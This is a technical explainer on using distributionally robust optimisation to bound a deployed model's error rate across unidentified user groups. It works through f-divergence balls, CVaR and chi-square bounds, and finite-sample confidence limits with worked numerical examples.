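# Bounding a deployed model's worst-group error with distributionally robust optimisation

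## What is being certified and what an f-divergence ball is

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a set of methods for making decisions that depend on a probability distribution nobody knows exactly. The analyst fixes a set of possible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and computes the highest average loss under any of them. For a machine-learning model, this is an upper limit on the error rate in every population of users in the set. If the set is large enough, those populations include every group above some minimum size, including groups nobody has identified.

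Such a limit is useful because an average over all users can look good while some of them get much worse answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to simulate the English of beginners with eight different first languages. ChatGPT-5.2 got 85.7% of the original questions right, but only between 68.8% (simulated Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (simulated French speakers) of the rewritten ones. If 5% of a test sample came from people who write like the simulated Arabic speakers and everyone else wrote standard English, overall accuracy would be 84.9%, a drop of 0.8 points that probably wouldn't cause alarm.

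The size of the gap for real users is less certain, because a program did the rewriting and the team chose the lowest proficiency level to make the effect clear. The gap also depends on the task. It was small on a test of following instructions, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 74.1% in second-language English and 74.7% in standard English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started from real requests and found a modest effect. They had a model translate Chinese users' prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. A one-point improvement in one aspect of a prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

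In each case the researchers suspected a particular trait and built a test for it. An evaluator who wants to protect every group has no complete list of traits to test, and often has no labels either. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out that most institutions that audit their models lack complete demographic data, either because they never collected it or because some of the people assessed decline to give it. Even with complete data, an evaluator would still have to choose how to divide people into groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varies far more across combinations of age and race than the breakdown by age alone or by race alone would suggest. The worst-off group can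 also change between runs of an audit. When Tomar reran an audit with complete labels and changed only the random seed, a different combination of race and sex came out worst in 58.4% of comparisons.

### The evaluator's problem

Before an assistant's general release, an evaluator grades its answers to 10,000 requests drawn at random from a pilot and finds 200 wrong. She knows nothing about who sent each request, but she wants an upper bound on the error rate for every group that makes up at least 5% of the requests. The errors could be spread evenly, giving every such group an error rate of 2%, or they could be concentrated in one group while everyone else sees almost none.

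She wants a certificate, which is a statement, with a confidence level, that average loss is below a limit for every group in a defined class. The *loss* is a number that measures how bad one output is. Under 0-1 loss, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0, so average loss is the error rate. A grader's severity score would also work, as long as each output gets a single number.

The *test distribution*, P, is the population of requests from which the 10,000 labelled examples were drawn. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the population of requests that the model receives after release, or the part of that population that comes from one group.

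A *group* is a component of P. In symbols, Q is a group with share a if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′

for some other distribution Q′. One can picture each request as the result of a biased coin toss: with probability a it comes from the group, and otherwise from the rest of the population. The evaluator chooses a smallest group share, α, and the guarantee covers every Q for which a is at least α. In her case α is 0.05. Both Li and colleagues and Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define groups in this way.

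The definition is very permissive. Members of a group need not be recognisable, and their requests need not differ in kind from other people's, since the same sentence may come from Q on one day and Q′ on the next. Speakers of a dialect qualify if they send enough requests. So does any artificial selection of requests that corresponds to no community, which is why guarantees over all groups tend to be cautious.

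### From likelihood ratios to a ball

The *likelihood ratio*, L, is how many times as likely a request is under Q as under P. Its average under P is always 1. The average loss under Q equals the average under P of L times the loss, so the evaluator doesn't need a sample from the group. Every group's error rate is a reweighted average of the errors in the test population, but she doesn't know the weights.

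If Q is a group with share a, then aQ never exceeds P, so L is at most 1/a. Conversely, if L never exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is never negative, and rescaling it gives Q′. The groups with a share of at least 5% are therefore exactly the distributions whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 20.

An *f-divergence* sums up the whole pattern of ratios in one number. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to L, and average under P:

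D(Q‖P) = average under P of f(L).

The result is zero when Q equals P and is never negative. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the common choices of f, three of which matter most here:

- Chi-square divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)².
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(t) = t log t − t + 1. The last two terms cancel in the average, which leaves the average of log L under Q.
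- Total variation has f(t) = ½|t − 1| and equals the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q.

The *ball* of radius r around P is the set of all distributions whose divergence from P is at most r. This ball is the ambiguity set, and the worst-case bound is the highest average loss under any distribution in it.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an assistant receives only three kinds of request.

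| Kind of request | Share under P | Share under Q | L | (L − 1)² | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1% |
| Translation | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Medical | 10% | 40% | 4 | 9 | 20% |

The error rate under P is 0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.3%. Under Q, the same model has an error rate of 9.0%. The largest ratio is 4, so Q can describe a group that makes up at most a quarter of P. If the group makes up exactly a quarter, the rest of P is 60% coding and 40% translation, with no medical requests, and has an error rate of 1.4%.

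The chi-square divergence of Q from P is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.08. Medical requests contribute 0.9 of the 1.08, because squaring gives large ratios more weight. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.2 × log 0.4 + 0.4 × log 4, or about 0.37. Total variation is 0.30, the amount of probability that moved from coding to medical.

Q is therefore on the edge of the chi-square ball of radius 1.08. If only the mix of the three kinds can change, the worst distribution in that ball has about 41% medical requests, 30% translation and 29% coding. Its error rate is 9.1%, which is the worst-case bound and is slightly above Q's own error rate. If the weights could also vary within a kind, the worst distribution would put more weight on the specific medical requests that the model gets wrong, and the bound would be much higher.

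Radii from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the divergence in the same way. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of one half in front of the chi-square divergence, so the 1.08 above would be 0.54 in their paper. Swapping P and Q also changes the divergence, from 1.08 to 0.675 in the example. The choice of f determines whether the ball can contain distributions that include requests that never occur under P. Chi-square and KL divergence are infinite for any such distribution, so no ball of finite radius contains it. A total variation ball does contain such distributions unless the analyst rules them out.

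### Where the idea came from

Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In later related work, control engineers designed controllers for the worst dynamics within a KL ball, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent modelled decision-makers who allow for a bounded error in their own model of the economy. In operations research, early ambiguity sets mostly fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these moments, so the sets included many implausible cases. In 2013, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed a divergence ball around the observed data, with a radius the analyst could adjust.

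Machine learning researchers adopted the method between about 2016 and 2018. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses a small ball to improve training. The worst-case loss inside it is roughly the average loss plus a penalty for variance. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) applied a larger ball to hidden groups in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They assumed a service that knows neither how many groups its users form nor who belongs to which, and proved that a chi-square ball of suitable radius bounds the loss of each group that exceeds a given share of users. They also worried that users who get bad results would leave and stop supplying data, so that the next model might serve the remaining members of their group even worse.

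### One ball, two purposes

The 2016 and 2018 papers use the same mathematics for different purposes, and their results are easy to confuse.

The first purpose is to account for sampling error. The evaluator observed an error rate of 2% in 10,000 requests, but the rate under P may be higher or lower. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, put a ball of radius ρ/n around the sample, where n is the sample size and ρ comes from a standard statistical table. The lowest and highest average losses in that ball form a confidence interval for the average loss under P, and its coverage becomes exact as n grows. For 95% confidence, ρ is 3.84, so the radius here is 0.000384. The half-width of the interval is approximately the square root of ρ times the variance of the loss divided by n. The variance here is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the half-width is 0.27 percentage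 points and the interval runs from 1.73% to 2.27%. With a million requests and the same error rate, it would run from 1.97% to 2.03%.

This ball need not contain P. It consists of reweightings of the sampled requests, so it cannot contain a population that includes any other requests. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) summarises why the interval is still valid. Some analysts choose the radius so that the ball covers the population with a set probability, but a smaller ball gives the same guarantee about the average loss, through a link to the statistical method of empirical likelihood.

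The second purpose is to guard against a different population, and here the radius stays fixed however much data the evaluator collects. If she graded ten million requests, she would know the error rate under P almost perfectly, but she would still not know which part of P a given group of users occupies. Her limit for groups of 5% would settle at some value above 2%. A chi-square ball that includes every group of 5% has a radius of 19, about fifty thousand times the radius used for the confidence interval. Duchi and Namkoong make the same distinction in their 2018 paper, where the radius shrinks when the goal is good performance under P and stays fixed when the goal is robustness to a shift.

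A paper that reports "the worst case over a divergence ball" may therefore be making no claim about groups, even if the radius is constant. Kuhn and colleagues describe results in which a constant radius sets the rate at which the risk of a wrong confidence bound falls as the sample grows. The reader has to check what the ball is supposed to contain. The evaluator needs it to contain groups of users, so she needs the fixed radius, plus an allowance for having only a sample of P.

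### Judging a model and training one

The evaluator's model is already trained, and her task is to find the worst distribution in the ball for that one model. She needs only the model's losses on test requests that were not used to train it. Under 0-1 loss, these are 10,000 zeros and ones. She does not need the model's weights, so the method works equally well for a system she can reach only through an interface.

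Most of the DRO literature addresses the harder problem of training, where the developer looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Each change to the model can change which distribution is worst, so the developer has to search for the model and the distribution together. Li and colleagues argue that models trained this way are often overly conservative, and that the methods do not scale to modern language and vision systems. They cite one earlier method that solves an optimisation problem with n² variables at every training step, which is 100 million variables for 10,000 examples. They therefore consider only evaluation, and their procedure accepts any model, however it was trained.

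## From a smallest group size to a worst-case error bound

To bound the error rate of every group that makes up at least 5% of requests, the evaluator first finds a radius large enough for the ball to contain all of those groups, then computes the highest average loss within that ball. She can derive the radius in a few lines of algebra. Computing the highest average loss means solving a small optimisation problem, which for some choices of f reduces to a formula she can evaluate by hand.

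### The radius

A group with a share of at least α has a likelihood ratio L between 0 and 1/α. Because f is convex, its graph between those two values never rises above the straight line that joins the endpoints. For every request, then,

f(L) ≤ (1 − αL) f(0) + αL f(1/α).

L averages 1 under P, so averaging both sides gives

D(Q‖P) ≤ α f(1/α) + (1 − α) f(0).

For chi-square, f(0) is 1 and f(1/α) is (1/α − 1)². The right-hand side becomes (1 − α)²/α + (1 − α), which simplifies to 1/α − 1. The same substitution gives the radius for KL divergence and total variation.

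| Divergence | Radius that covers every group of share α or more | At α = 5% | At α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 1/α − 1 | 19 | 99 |
| KL | log(1/α) | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Total variation | 1 − α | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the smallest radii that work. Suppose a group makes up exactly α of the requests and nobody outside it sends the same ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1/α on its own requests and 0 on all others, which puts it on the edge of the ball. People who write in a language that no one else in the test population uses come close to this case. A group whose requests overlap with other people's lies further inside the ball.

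The conversion can also be reversed to find the smallest group share that a published radius covers. A chi-square ball of radius r contains every group with a share of at least 1/(1 + r), and a KL ball of radius r contains every group with a share of at least e^(−r). *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses a radius of 0.5 for both divergences in its experiments. At that radius, a group is guaranteed to be in the ball only if it makes up at least about 67% of the population (chi-square) or 61% (KL). That may be reasonable for a moderate change in the mix of cases, but it would not protect a 5% minority.

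All of this depends on f(0) being finite. Kuhn and colleagues list two divergences for which it is infinite: the Neyman chi-square, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/t, and the likelihood divergence, with f(t) = −log t + t − 1. These are the ordinary chi-square and KL divergences with P and Q swapped. Under either, a group that never sends some kinds of request is infinitely far from P, so no finite radius covers all groups of a given size.

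### Two sources of confusion in published radii

Duchi and Namkoong define the chi-square divergence with a factor of one half, which makes the radius for 5% groups 9.5 instead of 19. If the evaluator entered 9.5 into software that omits the half, she would cover only groups of 9.5% or more and might never notice. Entering 19 into software that includes the half is safe, but it makes the bound looser than necessary because the ball then covers groups down to 2.6%.

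Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, as the table above does, but they use a radius of (1/α − 1)². For a smallest group of 5%, that is 361, but 19 would be enough. Their proof replaces (L − 1)² with (1/α − 1)² at every request, even though L averages 1 and so cannot be large everywhere. A ball of radius 361 covers every group down to 0.28% of requests, so an evaluator who uses it gets a looser bound because it also covers groups about eighteen times smaller than she asked for. The excess grows as groups get smaller, since the larger radius is the square of the sufficient one.

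For groups larger than half the population, the squared formula errs in the other direction. A group with 80% of the requests can have a divergence of 0.25, but the formula gives a radius of only 0.0625. The mistake doesn't affect their application, because they take the radius from the smallest group, and the smallest of two or more groups never exceeds half the population.

### Replacing the search over distributions

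The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so checking them one by one is hopeless. Duality turns the search into a minimisation over two numbers, η and λ:

worst-case bound = minimum over η and λ ≥ 0 of { η + λr + average under P of λ f\*((loss − η)/λ) }.

The function f\* is the *conjugate* of f, meaning that f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. For KL divergence, f\*(s) = e^s − 1.

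The right-hand side is an upper limit because, by the definition of f\*, st is never more than f(t) + f\*(s). Substituting t = L and s = (loss − η)/λ, multiplying by λ, and averaging under P gives an inequality whose left side is the average loss under Q minus η. Its right side is λ times the divergence, which is at most λr, plus the average of λ f\*. Adding η to both sides gives the expression in the braces.

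This argument works for any η and any positive λ, so a computer search that stops too early returns a bound that is a little too high, never too low. Duchi and Namkoong cite a theorem by Alexander Shapiro that the best pair of η and λ gives the worst-case loss exactly.

For one family of divergences the formula needs only η. The Cressie-Read family has a parameter k:

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

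Setting k = 2 gives half the chi-square divergence, and KL is the limit as k approaches 1. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let k\* = k/(k − 1). With a radius of ρ in this convention, Duchi and Namkoong's Lemma 1 states, for k above 1:

worst-case bound = minimum over η of { η + c × (average of (loss − η)₊^k\*)^(1/k\*) }, where c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

For chi-square, k and k\* are both 2, and c = √(1 + 2ρ). If the divergence is defined without the factor of 1/2, the radius becomes r = 2ρ and c = √(1 + r).

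Hashimoto and colleagues credit their chi-square formula to Duchi and Namkoong, but they print the constant as √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1). The factor of 2 is correct only for the halved divergence, which they do not use, so the constant should be √((1/α − 1)² + 1). At α = 5%, the printed constant is 26.9, the corrected one is 19.0, and the one for the smallest sufficient radius is √20, or about 4.5. The printed formula still gives a valid bound, because a larger constant can only raise it. The constant also does not affect training at a fixed η, where the developer minimises only the average of (loss − η)₊². However, a certificate computed with the printed formula will be needlessly high.

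The family becomes simpler still once the radius comes from α. Applying the radius formula to f_k gives c = (1/α)^(1/k\*), so that

worst-case bound = minimum over η of { η + ((1/α) × average of (loss − η)₊^k\*)^(1/k\*) }.

The only thing left to choose is the power k\*, which controls how strongly the bound reacts to the very largest losses.

### What the threshold does

Requests with losses below the threshold η drop out of the formula and have zero probability under the worst distribution. Above η, a request's likelihood ratio increases with the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, and with chi-square it is proportional to that excess. If η is below the smallest loss, every request keeps some weight. Hu and colleagues show that with KL divergence the worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss, so they never reach zero.

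As k grows without limit, k\* approaches 1 and the formula becomes

CVaR = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × average of (loss − η)₊ }.

This is *conditional value-at-risk* at level α, the average loss over the worst α share of cases. The best η is the loss that separates those cases from the rest. Every case with a loss above η gets a likelihood ratio of 1/α, however large the loss, and every case below η gets 0. Cases with a loss equal to η share the remaining probability.

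CVaR is the highest average loss under any distribution whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/α. These distributions are the evaluator's groups, so CVaR is exactly her worst-group average loss, and any other bound that holds for all of these groups must be at least as high. Duchi and Namkoong fit CVaR into the f-divergence framework by setting f to zero up to 1/α and to infinity beyond it.

### The mean and standard deviation formula

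Chi-square has a shortcut that needs no search. Let μ be the average loss under P and σ its standard deviation. The average loss under Q exceeds μ by the average under P of (L − 1)(loss − μ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most σ times the square root of the average of (L − 1)². The average of (L − 1)² is the chi-square divergence itself, which is at most r, so

average loss under Q ≤ μ + σ√r.

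Kuhn and colleagues prove a more general version, which uses the squared difference between a bounded function's means under P and Q, divided by the function's variance under P. The chi-square divergence is the largest value of this ratio over all bounded functions.

The inequality always holds. It is an equality if L = 1 + √r(loss − μ)/σ defines a valid probability distribution. This requires that L never be negative, so the smallest loss must be no more than σ/√r below the mean. Hu and colleagues derive the same expression for shifts in the mix of known categories, under a similar condition that the radius not be too large.

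The earlier example of three kinds of request meets the condition. The average error rate was 3.3%, the standard deviation across kinds was 5.6 percentage points, and the radius was 1.08, so the formula gives 3.3 + 5.6 × √1.08, or 9.1%, the same worst case as before. If the weights can also vary within a kind, the formula uses the standard deviation of the individual zeros and ones, which is 17.9 points, and the bound rises to 21.9%.

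Under 0-1 loss with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and the condition becomes r ≤ 1/p − 1. At the largest radius this allows, the formula gives 100%, so for error rates it is exact until the bound becomes vacuous.

### From a list of losses to a bound

Given n test losses and a smallest group share α, the evaluator can compute each bound in a few lines of code.

1. For CVaR, sort the losses from worst to best and average the first αn of them. If αn is not a whole number, count the last loss in part.
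2. For chi-square, compute the mean and the standard deviation (dividing by n), and add √(1/α − 1) standard deviations to the mean. If the smallest loss is too far below the mean for the formula to be exact, the result is still valid. A search over η in the square-root formula will give a lower one.
3. For KL, search over positive λ for the lowest value of λ log(average of e^(loss/λ)) + λ log(1/α). This is the general formula with the best η already substituted.
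4. For total variation with radius r, Kuhn and colleagues cite results that combine CVaR with the maximum loss. The bound is r times the maximum plus (1 − r) times the average of the worst 1 − r of cases.
5. If any result exceeds the largest loss possible, replace it with that largest loss.

The searches are quick because the expressions are convex in η and λ, so any local minimum is also the global one. These steps treat the sample as though it were P, so the evaluator still has to add an allowance for sampling error.

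### The evaluator's numbers

The worst 5% of the evaluator's 10,000 cases are 500 answers, made up of all 200 errors and 300 correct answers. The CVaR is therefore 200/500, or 40%.

At radius 19, the chi-square bound is 0.02 + √(19 × 0.0196), which is 63%. At radius 3.00, the KL bound is 87%. With Hashimoto and colleagues' radius of 361, the chi-square formula gives 268%, so the bound is capped at 100% and gives her no information. The table shows how the bounds depend on the smallest group share when the error rate is 2%.

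| Smallest group share α | CVaR | Chi-square, radius 1/α − 1 | KL | Total variation | Chi-square, radius (1/α − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 16% | 34% | 52% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| 10% | 20% | 44% | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 63% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the columns are valid for the same groups. They differ because a ball just large enough to hold every 5% group also holds many other distributions. In the chi-square ball's worst distribution, each error is 31.5 times as likely as under P. This ratio can be at most 20 for a 5% group, so the distribution describes a group with at most 3.2% of the requests. In the KL ball's worst distribution, the ratio is 43.

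A divergence limits an average over all requests, so a distribution can give some requests more than 1/α times their weight under P if it stays close to P elsewhere. The worst chi-square distribution draws 38% of its requests from the whole test population and 62% from a pool that contains only the errors. That pool is 2% of P, well below the group size she set out to protect. More generally, Duchi and Namkoong describe the bound from an f-divergence ball as a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different group sizes, and they add that it is hard to say precisely which group size corresponds to a given ball. The formula for the radius guarantees that the ball includes every group of share α, but it does not exclude smaller groups.

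### Why the error rate decides everything

Under 0-1 loss, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. With α at 5%, a model that is right 98% of the time still has a bound of 40%, and better computation will not lower it. The bound is this high because the definition of a group allows one that contains every error. If errors make up 2% of requests, the worst 5% group contains all of them, and the rest of the group is correct answers. If errors make up at least 5% of requests, some 5% group consists entirely of errors.

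To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% in every group with at least 5% of the requests, the evaluator needs an average error rate of at most 0.5%, or 50 errors in 10,000 answers. Her model's average error rate is 2%, so she can make that guarantee only for groups with at least 20% of the requests. Under the looser chi-square bound, the average error rate would have to be much lower, at 0.052%, or about 5 errors in 10,000. Under the KL bound, it would have to be about 4 errors in a million billion, which no test could establish.

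The bound also does not depend on where the errors fall. Suppose one model spreads its 200 errors evenly over all users, and another makes all 200 on requests from a single dialect group with 5% of the traffic. Both models get the same bound of 40%, although speakers of the dialect see an error rate of 2% from the first model and 40% from the second.

Hu and colleagues prove that this happens for every f-divergence ball. In any worst-case distribution, replacing the weights on the errors with their average, and doing the same for the correct answers, leaves the error rate unchanged. Because f is convex, this cannot increase the divergence, so the new distribution is still in the ball. The worst case therefore depends on only two weights, one for errors and one for correct answers, and the error rate under P determines both. The bound rises with that error rate until the bound reaches 100%.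 Choosing the model with the lower bound is then the same as choosing the one with the lower average error, unless both bounds are 100%.

This is a serious weakness for someone worried about unlisted groups. The 40% limit holds for every 5% group, named or not, but it depends only on the average error rate and the chosen α. To get a lower limit, she needs either losses with more detail than right and wrong or a reason to rule out some groups, such as recorded attributes that define them.

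### When graded losses help

Replacing zeros and ones with severity scores does not help by itself. Suppose 160 of the 200 errors are minor and score 0.1, and 40 are serious and score 1. The average loss is 0.0056 and CVaR at 5% is 0.112, again 20 times the average. This ratio holds whenever fewer than 5% of requests have any loss, because the worst group can then contain all of them. The bound of 0.112 is lower than 0.4 only because most errors now score 0.1 instead of 1, and it limits average severity rather than the error rate.

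The gain comes when losses differ more between groups than within them. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. They point out that it can be loose when a group with a low average loss also has a few very high losses. Suppose a grader scores how unhelpful each answer is, from 0 to 1. Every answer to a 5% dialect group scores 0.3, and every other answer scores 0.1. CVaR at 5% is 0.3, which equals the dialect group's average. The chi-square and KL bounds are also 0.3, because the worst distribution in the ball puts all its weight on that group. If the averages stay the same but each loss is either 0 or 1, the error rate is 30% in the dialect group, 10% elsewhere and 11% overall. Some 5% group then contains only errors, so every bound is 100%.

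If an assistant gives different answers to the same request, the evaluator can also obtain graded losses by collecting several answers to each request and recording the fraction that are wrong. With only one answer per request, the worst group can include requests that the model failed by chance, although no real population of users could be selected by those chance failures. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of failing on every request, independently each time. The CVaR is 40% with one answer per request, about 13% with ten, and about 5% with a hundred. The correct value is 2%. If instead the model fails on the same 200 requests every time, the fractions are still zeros and ones, and the bound stays at 40%.

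Averaging of this kind cannot raise CVaR. Lambros and Melo (2026), in *Welfare at Risk*, use the same fact in economics to study the people a policy harms most. The average outcome in the worst-affected share of individuals is at least as bad as the same measure computed after replacing each person's outcome with the mean for people with the same observed characteristics. They credit an equivalent result to earlier work by Kallus and note that it holds for any quantity with a finite average. They treat the inequality as a warning, because averages hide some of the harm to individuals. The evaluator can use it to her advantage when the variation she averages away is the model's own randomness. If she averages over different users' requests, she loses the guarantee for any group that those averages conceal.

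### Choosing a divergence

If the promise concerns groups above a minimum share, CVaR is the natural choice. It gives the lowest valid bound and needs no optimisation software, and a reader with no statistics can understand "the average over the worst 5% of cases". The bound also covers some communities smaller than 5%, because coverage depends on the likelihood ratio rather than the number of members. A community with 1% of the requests is covered if no request is more than 20 times as likely in that community as in the whole test population.

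The other members of the Cressie-Read family lie between CVaR and KL. When their radii are matched to the same α, the balls are nested, and a larger k gives a smaller ball. For the evaluator's data, the bound is 63% at k = 2 (chi-square), 50% at k = 4 and 44% at k = 10, falling towards the CVaR value of 40%. None improves on CVaR for the promise she wants to make.

A ball is more useful when the feared population is not a large component of P. For example, a type of request that was rare in the pilot might become common after release. If a type makes up 0.1% of the test requests, it can make up at most 2% of a 5% group, compared with 14% under the matched chi-square ball and 53% under the KL ball. CVaR at 5% therefore gives no protection against increases beyond 2%. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing between chi-square and KL according to how concentrated the expected shift is. The quadratic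 penalty in chi-square limits large weights on a few categories more than KL does, so KL is better suited to a concentrated shift. The radius should then come from evidence about the shift, not from a minimum group share. Lambros and Melo do this for a policy that moves to a new population, using a divergence ball around the distribution of observed characteristics with a radius proportional to the expected change.

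Chi-square also has the practical advantage that its bound needs only a mean and a standard deviation, so an evaluator can compute it from a published summary. Hashimoto and colleagues chose chi-square for training because it is straightforward to optimise and did better than other f-divergence balls in their experiments. For losses with no upper limit, Duchi and Namkoong point out that the KL worst case is finite only if the average of an exponential of the loss is finite, which is a much stronger condition than finite variance. Scores between 0 and 1 always satisfy it.

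Total variation is a poor way to cover small groups, as the 97% in the table shows, but its radius is easy to interpret. If at most 3% of requests change after release, a 2% error rate can rise to at most 5%, even if the model gets every changed request wrong.

How to choose f and the radius for training is less clear. Duchi and Namkoong call this an important open question and offer two rules of thumb. The developer can split the data into five groups by the value of the outcome, hold out part of each group, and pick the settings that do best on the worst group. Or she can tune the settings on a small sample from a population that the model serves badly, if she has one. They state that neither method extends the formal guarantee, which still covers only the ball defined by the chosen f and radius.

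## Allowing for a finite test sample

The evaluator calculated her 40% bound as if her 10,000 requests were the whole test distribution. Another 10,000 requests from the same pilot might have contained 180 or 225 errors, which would have given a bound of 36% or 45%. Her certificate has to hold despite this variation, and she chooses a confidence level of 95%.

An uncorrected bound also tends to be too low. The search over η and λ picks the values that give the lowest bound on this particular sample, so on average the result is at most the true bound, and usually lower. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) describes the same effect in decision-making, where the option that looks best in the data typically does worse in use. This is known as the optimizer's curse.

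### A theorem with the right rate and unusable constants

Duchi and Namkoong prove a limit on the gap between the worst-case bound computed from a sample and the true one. Their Theorem 2 covers the Cressie-Read divergences with k above 1, for a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and M, where M is at least 1. If n is at least 3 and at least k, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t) the gap is at most

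10 × n^(−1/max(k\*, 2)) × c² × M × max(c/(c − 1), 2) × (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)).

Here k\* = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), as in the dual formula.

For groups of 5% the chi-square radius is 19, which is ρ = 9.5 in their convention. With k = 2, c² is 20 and the factor max(c/(c − 1), 2) is 2. For 95% confidence t is log 40, or 3.69, so the last factor is 5.2 when n is 10,000. The margin is therefore 10 × 0.01 × 20 × 1 × 2 × 5.2, or about 21, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The evaluator would need about 6.6 million requests to bring the margin below 1, and about 3.5 billion to bring it to 0.05.

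The theorem still shows how the error shrinks as n grows. For k of 2 or more, the error falls as n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. For smaller k it falls more slowly, as n^(−1/k\*). Duchi and Namkoong also prove lower bounds with the same powers of n, both for estimating the worst-case loss of one model and for training a model to minimise it, so no estimator could improve on these rates for every population.

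The lower bounds don't rule out much better constants. In the evaluator's setting, their Theorem 3 implies only that any estimator has an expected error of at least 0.002 for some population. That is about ten thousand times smaller than the margin of 21, although the two numbers measure slightly different things (an expected error and a 95% margin).

### Why rare losses slow the rate

If a model gets one request in 10,000 wrong, a sample of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no errors. The computed bound is then zero for every divergence, as it would be for a perfect model. This matters more when the worst distribution in the ball strongly magnifies rare errors. When the radius matches a group share of α and the error rate p is small, the true bound is roughly (p/α)^(1/k\*).

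| k | k\* | Rate | Data needed to halve the margin | True bound at α = 5% if 1 answer in 10,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-square) | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 4.4% |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 11% |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 20% |

CVaR for the same model is 0.2%, and the KL bound is 40%. The theorem does not cover KL, which is the limiting case as k approaches 1, because k\* grows without limit there.

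A sample of size n can easily miss errors with a frequency near 1/n, which contribute about n^(−1/k\*) to the true bound. No estimator can determine from an error-free sample whether to include that contribution. Ordinary sampling noise shrinks as n^(−1/2), so when k is below 2 the contribution of unseen errors shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. Duchi and Namkoong derive their lower bounds from such cases, using a loss that is usually 0 and otherwise M. The slow rates apply to the hardest population at each sample size. For a fixed population, under smoothness conditions, the parameters of a model trained this way converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

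### An exact limit when answers are right or wrong

The evaluator's CVaR depends only on α, which she chose, and the error rate under P, which is the only unknown. An upper confidence limit on that error rate, divided by α, is a valid upper limit on every group's error rate at once, so she doesn't need the theorem.

The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which comes from the binomial distribution and holds at every sample size. With x errors in n independent requests, the 95% upper limit is the 95th percentile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution, which any statistics package can compute. For 200 errors in 10,000 requests, the limit is 2.25%. Dividing by 0.05 gives 45%. Her first real certificate is therefore that, with 95% confidence, no group with at least 5% of the test distribution has an error rate above 45%.

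Sampling error adds only five percentage points to the 40% she started with. The limit would be 58% with 20 errors in 1,000 requests, and 40.5% with the same error rate in a million. Beyond a few thousand requests, a better model or a narrower class of groups would lower the limit far more than a bigger test would.

The same limit works for any f-divergence ball, because under 0-1 loss every such bound rises with the error rate. Replacing 2% with 2.25% raises the chi-square bound from 63% to 67%. This increase of four percentage points allows for the finite test sample, for which Theorem 2 adds a margin of 21, or 2,100 percentage points.

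The allowance matters more when she has a target. If the error rate in every 5% group must be no more than 10%, she seemed able to accept 50 errors in 10,000 test examples, but after allowing for sampling she can accept only 38.

### How many requests a small group needs

To keep worst-group error within a target limit τ when the smallest group's share is α, the upper confidence limit on the average error rate must be no more than τα. If a test of n requests finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so the evaluator needs about 3/(τα) requests. If she finds any errors, she needs a larger sample. The table gives approximate sample sizes for τ = 10%.

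| Smallest group share α | Highest average error rate allowed | Requests if there are no errors | If there are 5 errors | If there are 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 600 | 2,100 | 5,800 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,500 | 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 105,000 | 291,000 |

In a service with ten million users, a community of ten thousand accounts for 0.1% of requests if its members use the service as much as everyone else. To promise every group of that size an error rate of at most 10%, the evaluator must grade about 30,000 requests and find no errors.

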